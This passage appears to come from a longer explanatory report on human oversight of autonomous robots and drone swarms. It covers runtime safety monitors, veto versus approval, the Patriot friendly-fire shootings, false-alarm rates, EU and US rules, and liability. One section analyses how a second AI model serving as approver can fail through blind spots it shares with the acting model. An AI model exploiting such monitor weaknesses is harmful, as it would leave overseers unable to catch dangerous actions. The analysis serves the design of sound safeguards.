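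Adding criteria creates conflicts between them. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft about to hit the ground and cross a forbidden boundary at the same time. If separate monitors handle the two dangers and the system avoids the ground first, the aircraft may cross the boundary. An integrated system could choose a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it would take longer and cost more to build.

Auto GCAS would not intervene if a pilot flew safely to the wrong airfield, just as a barrier function would not stop the drone's shears from cutting the wrong cable.

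### A person who may say no

Auto GCAS lets a machine overrule a person. With a human veto, a person can overrule the machine, which acts unless somebody stops it in time. The robot doesn't have to wait for an answer, but it also goes ahead when the supervisor is too busy to respond, whereas an approval gate would stop it.

The US Army's Patriot air defence system can require an operator's approval to fire or give the operator only a veto, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only after an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight. Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, argued against relying on automatic mode long before the accidents of 2003.

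On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot system classified it as a missile attacking the battery's radar. The aircraft did not send back the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft, probably because its transponder had lost power. The Patriot crew launched a missile and killed both airmen.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the missile crew had about one minute to decide. The crew launched the missile themselves, so this was not a pure veto, but they had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a wider picture of the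 airspace that might have contradicted the radar.

A minute is far longer than a drone has to respond to a gust. The extra time didn't help here because the crew had little independent information and a rule requiring them to fire.

After this accident, commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that someone would check again before the system fired. Later, electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. In automatic mode, that order also removed the last barrier to firing, and the system shot down a US Navy F-18, killing its pilot.

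The official reviews emphasize different causes. US Central Command's investigators blamed the Tornado's transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board also cited the crew's training, the firing doctrine and Patriot's overly broad criteria for identifying missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, called the operating protocol "largely automatic" and recommended more operator control. In the F-18 case, an Army board wanted to reprimand the officer for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley considered this unfair because the board was judging with hindsight.

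More time doesn't guarantee that somebody will use a veto. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a US Navy investigation into another friendly-fire incident, in December 2024. After someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", word of a possible mistake spread for several minutes, but nobody gave an order.

Suppose each bridge drone announces an unusual move ten seconds in advance and proceeds unless the supervisor objects. If she receives an average of four announcements a minute, takes an average of 12 seconds to judge each one, and works through them in order, the queue formula implies that about 85% of the moves will start before she has decided. A veto therefore suits slow actions with long notice, or actions that would be acceptable even if nobody reviewed them.

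### A false alarm every eight minutes

A system can be right about almost everything it sees and still be wrong in a large share of the cases where it acts. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft in the 30 days of the war, and nine enemy missiles that Patriot engaged. Patriot's two mistaken shootings of friendly aircraft amount to about one in 20,000 flights, but they make up 18% of the eleven engagements Hawley counts.

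Software that checks each of the swarm's 2,000 velocity commands per second has this problem too. If one check in a million produces a false alarm, a drone stops for no reason every 500 seconds, or about 58 times in an eight-hour shift. If there is one real danger per shift and the software catches it, fewer than 2% of the stops are justified. The supervisor would soon learn to expect false alarms.

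To limit false stops to one per shift, the monitor could make only one mistake in about 58 million checks. Requiring three bad readings in a row before a stop adds only 20 milliseconds, but it may not be enough, because bad readings tend to cluster, as lost radio messages do. Sunlight on a lens may spoil 50 in a row. False stops per flight hour are therefore a more useful measure than errors per check.

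The disruption from false alarms depends as much on what happens afterward as on how often they occur. If a barrier function wrongly orders full braking for one cycle, the drone loses 0.05 m/s and carries on. If the monitor instead holds each drone until the supervisor releases it, and each release takes her a minute, 58 false stops take up almost an hour of her shift.

Making the monitor less sensitive reduces false alarms but causes it to miss more real dangers. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS, in which false alarms have to be rare, with lift doors, which should reopen at the slightest sign of a person because a false alarm delays the lift by only a few seconds. A drone near people is more like a lift door if it has somewhere safe to stop.

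### When the monitor breaks, and when stopping is dangerous

A Simplex system is safe only if the monitor and the backup controller run correctly. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects the machine only from faults in the main controller. Designers can detect some other failures by having each component send a regular heartbeat and by rejecting readings outside a plausible range, but they then have to choose how the robot responds to a failure.

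If a subsystem it relies on fails, Auto GCAS does not take over and lets the pilot's actions through, because a recovery based on bad data could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. A conscious pilot can keep flying without it. The fail-closed rule in *GAP* blocks the action instead, which is sensible for a drone on the ground because it has no pilot to take over and loses nothing by waiting.

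Blocking a command may not stop a drone in the air, because it may continue with the last velocity command it received. The motor controller therefore needs its own fallback. Hovering requires working position sensors, which may be the part that failed. Landing requires clear ground, and there may be a river or a road below the bridge.

Stopping can be dangerous in traffic as well. Suppose a monitor's false alarm makes a driverless car brake hard at 30 m/s, with another car one second behind. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and both cars brake equally hard, the second car needs a 45 m gap to avoid a collision but has only 30 m. The cars collide, even though braking looked like the cautious action.

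When one drone in a dense swarm stops, every drone behind it may have to brake or swerve. If a drone follows another at 10 m/s and reacts half a second late, it needs a gap of 5 m to avoid hitting the drone in front, or 8 m to stay 3 m away. If a false alarm occurs every eight minutes, each one could interrupt much of the swarm, and some drones might have no free space to swerve into.

Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative to blocking and permitting. The drone stores the last plan that passed the safety check, which includes a safe place to finish. If the software can't find a new safe plan, the drone follows the stored one. For a drone under the deck, this might mean flying 20 m into open air and hovering there. The stored plan gets less reliable with each second because people and other drones keep moving, but following it is better than stopping where the fault occurred.

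### Could another AI model approve the action?

A second AI model could judge some of the things that a formula can't, such as whether a photograph shows the disused cable. It could also answer faster than the supervisor. Even if it took two seconds per answer, it could easily handle four requests a minute, but it would be far too slow to check each velocity command. An AI approver therefore fits between the control loop and the supervisor, and could review short plans.

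The main difficulty is that both models may make the same mistake. A second copy of the same model, given the same image, could easily miss the same cable, and the printed notice that fooled the hospital robot might also fool its approver. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that ordinary redundancy remains vulnerable to faults that learned components share, and proposes combining different algorithms or different kinds of sensors.

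Suppose the acting model proposes something dangerous once in 1,000 actions. If the approver misses 5% of these and its errors are independent of the acting model's, one in 20,000 of all proposed actions will be dangerous and still get approved. If the two share blind spots and the approver misses 60%, that rises to about one in 1,700. Testing the approver on randomly chosen dangerous actions would not reveal this, because in use it has to catch the ones the acting model has already missed.

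Two AI systems are probably a weaker check than two people, especially if the systems come from the same developer or learned from similar data. Two people can also make the same mistake, particularly when the second trusts the first, but they usually have different experience, and either can walk over and look at the cable. No trial with robots appears to have compared the two kinds of check. One advantage of AI systems is that engineers can run both on thousands of recorded dangers and count how many both miss.

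An AI approver should also start with less power than a person. If it can refuse a plan or send it to the supervisor but can't widen the envelope, the drone stays within limits a person approved even when the AI wrongly approves a plan. The drone still needs a safe fallback because the AI can wrongly refuse a plan and cause a false stop.

Experts still consider permissions for AI agents unfinished work. In Gekker, Steratore and colleagues' *AI Security Priorities* (2026), leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society ranked permission frameworks for AI agents third in importance and formal verification of security properties ninth. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that could profit from these priorities.

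### Proofs, simulations and flights

Recent work on monitors includes all three kinds of evidence, but rarely for the same system. Mousavi and colleagues can prove that the filter will always find a safe command within a given region for linear systems, in which doubling a command doubles its effect. Their examples are a simple moving mass and an aircraft. A drone in gusty wind is only roughly linear, so the proof would need a margin for the difference.

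Ramaswamy and Wang (2026), in *Managed Autonomy at Runtime*, describe a system that gives each robot one of five levels of permission, called gears, and requires agreement within the group for some actions. They prove that, under stated assumptions, the robots will not collide. In 10,000 simulated runs of an assembly cell with three robot arms, using fault sizes from measurements of a real arm, the system detected 99.6% of anomalies, compared with 2.1% for a monitor designed for a single agent.

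That is a large improvement over a weak baseline. The abstract reports no false-alarm rate and no hardware trial. Arms are also easier to stop than drones, because they are fixed in place and a loss of power doesn't make them fall from the air.

The best hardware evidence for swarms is still the outdoor trial in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, in which software detected all 140 staged collision attempts. If those attempts were typical, this result gives 95% confidence that the system misses no more than about 2% of such dangers. Lowering that limit to about 0.2% would take about 1,400 attempts without a miss.

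False alarms are much easier to measure because nobody has to stage a collision. Twenty drones on ordinary flights make 58 million checks in a shift. Three shifts without a false stop would give 95% confidence that the average is below one per shift, at least in the weather and light of those three days.

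## What do laws and regulators accept in place of a person approving every action?

The bridge company could enforce the supervisor's limits with software, but the law would also have to allow movements she hasn't individually approved. The main rules for robots, civil drones and weapons in the European Union and the United States do allow this. Regulators approve a product, a company or a type of operation in advance, and usually want a person to be able to step in.

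Much of this law is unfinished as of December 2026. The EU's rules on human oversight do not yet apply to anyone, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is overdue for an update, and US aviation regulators are still working on a new drone rule.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the human oversight rules as amended in July 2026, requires companies that put these systems on the market to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, override its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state".

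None of this requires a person to approve an action beforehand. Legislators did require something close to that for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for police and border control. Such a check would often take too long for a robot's movements, though a match can usually wait for it.

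These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, such as remote identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

### Which robots it reaches

The Omnibus also removed most industrial robots from the direct scope of Article 14. It moved machinery, including factory arms and warehouse robots, to a part of the Act where almost none of the Act's requirements apply. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, the EU's safety law for machines.

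| Robot | Source of its oversight rules |
|---|---|
| Factory arm or warehouse robot | Machinery Regulation, with new AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
| Civil drone | Aviation rules, with no fixed date for the AI requirements |
| Surgical robot, if its AI is high-risk | Article 14 itself, from 2 August 2028 |
| Robot that identifies people remotely | Article 14 itself, from 2 December 2027 |

The Commission must ensure that the machinery rules "reflect" the AI Act's requirements, but for aviation it only has to take those requirements into account. The bridge drones could therefore get weaker oversight rules than a warehouse robot. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* warns that even for machinery, the effect depends on what the Commission writes.

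It is also unclear which AI inside a robot counts as high-risk. AI in a product is high-risk only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and the product needs an outside assessment. The Omnibus defines a safety component as one meant to reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them, but its introduction excludes AI intended solely for automation or convenience. A company could argue that a route-planning model is only automation, and a regulator could reply that a bad route can send the robot into somebody.

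The machinery rules require an outside assessment for certain learned systems that perform safety functions. A learned monitor that stops the robot could therefore face stricter rules than the AI model that moves it.

Older designs get extra time where Article 14 applies directly. A manufacturer that sells the first unit of a surgical robot before August 2028 can keep selling that model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

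The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, is due to replace a 2006 directive in January 2027. Under the regulation, a machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act outside its defined task and movement space, a limit similar to an approved envelope. An autonomous mobile machine must also let a supervisor stop it remotely or send it to a safe position, and must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of what it is doing.

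These requirements are written for one machine at a time. They set no limit on how many machines a supervisor may watch, although one person could hardly have a complete view of twenty. Article 14 has a similar gap because it refers to "the system". If the whole swarm is one system, a single stop must bring the group to a safe state. If each drone is its own system, twenty stop buttons might satisfy the wording, even though nobody could press them all in time.

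### Is a stop button enough when harm takes a fifth of a second?

The bridge drone's shears close before anyone could press a stop button, so the button can't prevent the drone from cutting the wrong cable. Whether a robot like this would meet Article 14 depends on how one interprets the article.

On a strict reading, a button that is always pressed too late would not satisfy Article 14, which requires effective oversight that aims to prevent or minimize risks. The manufacturer would have to slow the blades down or make the drone grip the cable and wait before cutting.

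A more lenient reading relies on the words "as appropriate and proportionate", which qualify everything Article 14 requires a person to be able to do. The article is also aimed particularly at risks that remain after the manufacturer has met the Act's other requirements, including risk management and robustness. On this reading, software can handle the first fifth of a second, before a person can react, and the stop button is there to prevent another wrong cut.

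The supervisor could arguably also exercise oversight before the action. Article 14 says she must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, so she could refuse to let the drone cut anything in gusty wind. But the article lists the stop button separately, so limits approved in advance would not obviously replace it.

The lenient reading seems better, because the strict one would count against any machine that acts faster than a person, including one that brakes automatically to avoid hitting somebody. But a manufacturer should not be able to use a stop button as an excuse for leaving people unprotected from a fast-moving danger. The Machinery Regulation already treats emergency stops as a backup to other protective measures, and doesn't require one where it would not reduce the risk.

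No court has settled the question, since the duty does not yet apply. The Commission must issue guidelines on the high-risk requirements. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has already published its *Human oversight guideline*, but a national agency cannot decide what an EU regulation means.

A broader objection is that human oversight may not work even when the person has time. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the EU is relying on oversight without evidence that it reduces risks. For robots, that criticism is largely fair, because hardly anyone has measured how well supervisors catch dangerous requests. This is a reason to test supervisors, but it doesn't justify removing the stop button, which costs little and can end a failure that lasts longer than a second.

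### One pilot and many drones

US aviation law deals with groups of robots more directly. Part 107, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) rules for small drones, prohibits one person from flying more than one drone at a time. A company can ask the FAA to waive this rule if it can show that the operation would be safe. The bridge company would need a waiver for one person to fly twenty drones. Light shows with hundreds of drones also use these waivers.

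The waiver allows an operation under stated conditions without requiring anyone to approve each drone's path, but the remote pilot in command remains directly responsible for the whole flight. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) includes an improved waiver process "with AI" in its timeline, so software may later help with waiver approvals.

Flights beyond the pilot's sight also need special permission. In November 2026, the FAA allowed Skyways to fly an autonomous aircraft from Louisiana to a Shell platform in the Gulf, according to RTTNews' *FAA Authorizes Long-Range Drone Operations Over Gulf Of America* (2026). The permission covers a pipeline inspection and a simulated delivery. The FAA granted it under Section 927 of a 2024 law, which lets the agency approve certain operations by waiver.

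The FAA has proposed a more general set of rules, called Part 108, to make such flights routine. AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026) describes the aim as replacing a "cumbersome waiver-based approval system". A companion rule, Part 146, would regulate companies that provide supporting services, such as traffic management.

Part 108, as proposed in August 2025, would license companies instead of pilots. A company with a permit for aerial surveying could have up to 25 active drones, so the bridge swarm would be within the limit. Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight* explains that companies with a certificate, which requires more safety procedures, could run larger fleets. Every company would need approval for the area where it planned to fly. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025)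 lists further duties, including staff training, detailed records and cybersecurity.

The proposal replaces the pilot at the controls with flight coordinators, who watch the flights and step in when necessary, and an operations supervisor, who has overall responsibility. This is close to the supervisor's job at the bridge. However, a cap on fleet size is a crude collective constraint, because it limits how many drones a company flies but not how many of them gather over a footpath.

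None of this is law yet. The FAA missed the 2 April 2026 deadline that an executive order had set for the final rule. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* reports that the agency reopened comments on right-of-way and collision avoidance in January and sent a draft for White House review in July. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December, four days before a deadline set by Congress, that the review was still under way.

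### Five hundred drones over Lake Eola

Advance approval can establish little about a particular flight. On 21 December 2024, an accident injured a boy at a holiday show in Orlando, Florida, where the company Sky Elements flew about 500 drones over Lake Eola. The FAA had given permission for the show, according to ABC News' *FAA probes holiday drone show accident that injured a boy in Florida*.

At about 18:30, several drones lost control and fell rapidly. One hit a child in the face and chest and seriously injured him, according to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents. Each drone weighed 2.18 pounds (about 1 kg), according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB report into Orlando drone accident finds multiple errors*. Ignoring air resistance, a drone that heavy reaches 15 J of kinetic energy,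 the lower US limit for flights over people, after falling 1.5 m.

According to DroneXL (2025), investigators found that several drones had not properly received a launch parameter file, which contained information about their flight paths. The show's position was also off by 7 degrees. The local broadcaster WDBO adds that the operator had set the buffer of the geofence, a software boundary around the show, to 5 m instead of the company's usual 1 m. Presumably, the wider buffer let drones stray farther before the software reacted.

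If the whole show had been rotated 7 degrees around one point, a drone 100 m from that point would have been about 12 m from its planned position. The drones would still have been the right distance from one another, so a check on separation alone would not have detected the error. If only some drones had the new file, drones could also have flown too close together. The NTSB's findings are preliminary and do not establish how much each error contributed.

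The FAA could not have detected any of this, because it gave permission before the crew loaded the drones that evening. In a better launch procedure, each drone could report a hash of its flight file, and the launch software could refuse to start unless all 500 matched. That would reveal a missing file but not a 7-degree error in every copy. To catch that error, the crew could compare the planned boundary with the real shoreline, or fly one drone around the boundary first.

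Crews have little time for these checks just before a show. Sky Elements told the NTSB that it would allow more time on site to reduce the pressure. The company was probably right to start there, because even a careful pilot could not have corrected hundreds of flight paths once the drones were in the air.

### Weapons that respond faster than people

US weapons policy includes a specific provision for attacks that are too fast for a person to make each decision. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve each target.

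Senior officials must normally review an autonomous weapon before development begins and again before the military uses it. The directive exempts some defensive systems from this review if an operator supervises them. The exempt systems may defend places with people in them, such as bases and ships, against attacks that leave little time to respond or involve many incoming weapons at once. They may target only objects such as missiles, not people. The operator must be able to end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage.

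Suppose ten missiles are approaching a ship at 700 m/s and the ship's radar detects them 10 km away. The crew has about 14 seconds, or 1.4 seconds per missile if one person must approve every shot. Under the directive, the crew can instead turn the defence on when an attack is likely and interrupt it if something goes wrong.

This provision accounts for the speed of an attack and the number of attackers, but the directive sets no limit on how many weapons an operator may supervise. The operator's ability to interrupt the weapons is limited, as the Patriot shootings of friendly aircraft showed.

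The Department does not appear to have updated the 2023 text, although an update was due by 3 September 2026. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the update within 90 days and a review every year after that.

Analysts disagree about how much definitions of autonomous weapons should change. *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain of software, from detecting a target to attacking it, as one weapon system. That would suit swarms, where the decision to attack may not happen inside any single drone. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* calls for clearer definitions instead, because people often confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

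Congress may also put part of the policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft that repeats the requirement for appropriate human judgement. The draft would also require commanders and operators to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

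### Judging each attack or judging the system's use

Campaigners want more than this. The British group Article 36 has called since 2013 for meaningful human control over individual attacks, and the international coalition Stop Killer Robots also demands meaningful human control. They argue mainly that the law of war requires people to judge whether a target is military and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Both judgments depend on the situation at the time of the attack, which a commander can't fully know when activating a weapon hours earlier. Many campaigners also think it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill a person, however accurate it is.

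The US government argues for human judgement over how a weapon system is used, rather than over each shot. A commander can study the area, choose which kinds of targets the weapon may attack, and decide how long it will operate. When ten missiles are approaching, these earlier decisions may be better informed than approvals given every 1.4 seconds. Requiring a person to approve every shot could also leave a ship's crew defenceless.

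The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because one attack can involve many shots. A commander who sends twenty drones against one radar station at a known time could judge that as a single attack. They disagree more about a weapon that searches a large area for hours, since it may carry out several attacks that nobody has judged separately. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes human supervision of such operations, limits on their targets, area, duration and scale, and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The limits resemble an approved envelope, and they seem more useful than arguing over the word "control", because a commander can check whether a mission complies with them.

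Countries have discussed these questions in Geneva under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade. They have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. At the start of 2026, the last scheduled year of the talks, they had produced a draft text but no treaty. The group of experts was due to report to a review conference that November. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a binding agreement there.

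### Who is responsible when nobody approved the act?

The regimes differ mainly in what the authorities approve in advance:

| Regime | What the authorities approve | What people must do | Does it address many robots at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU product rules | A machine or AI system | Supervise it and be able to stop it | No |
| Part 107 waiver | An operation under stated conditions | One pilot takes responsibility for the flight | Yes |
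| Proposed Part 108 | A company, its fleet and its flying area | Trained staff watch the flights and step in | Yes, through fleet size |
| Directive 3000.09 | A weapon system | Commanders and operators judge its use | Many attackers, but not many weapons |

Only the EU's rule on remote identification makes people verify a single result before anyone acts on it.

Suppose ten bridge drones gather over the footpath without anyone approving it, and one loses power and injures a worker. Under current US rules, the supervisor would be directly responsible for the flight if she was the pilot in command, even though software chose the paths. Part 108 would place more of the responsibility on the company.

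In the EU, the worker could also bring a claim against the manufacturer. A new product liability directive covers products sold from 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The defect could be hard to find in a swarm. One company may have built the drones, another the AI model and a third the software that coordinates the drones, and each part may have worked as its maker intended. If the drones gathered because of how the parts interacted, each company could blame the others. Regulators could prevent some of these disputes by requiring one company to take responsibility for the whole swarm's behaviour before allowing it to fly.

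For autonomous weapons, responsibility falls on commanders and operators. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, explains that anyone who authorizes, directs or operates such a weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. A commander who turns on a ship's defences is therefore responsible for deciding to use them, and for when and where they are used. But a commander who took proper care may have done nothing unlawful even if the weapon hits the wrong target. There may then be nobody to punish, although the government may owe compensation.

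The opposite danger is that the nearest person takes the blame for something she couldn't have prevented. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. This could easily happen to a supervisor with a stop button. If a drone injures someone half a second after the first sign of trouble, an investigator may find that the supervisor failed to stop it, even though she had too little time to react.

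It would be fairer to hold people responsible for what they could control. The supervisor could decide whether to launch in gusty wind, the company decided how many drones she had to watch, and the manufacturer chose how the drones would respond to a fault. Placing all the responsibility on the company, as Part 108 might come close to doing, would protect supervisors but could also make them less careful, because a pilot who may lose her licence has a strong reason to check the flight file.

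Signed tokens and logs would help investigators work out who set which limits. Investigators can use them to trace a flight to the person who authorized it, but not to determine whether that person could have foreseen what the swarm would do.
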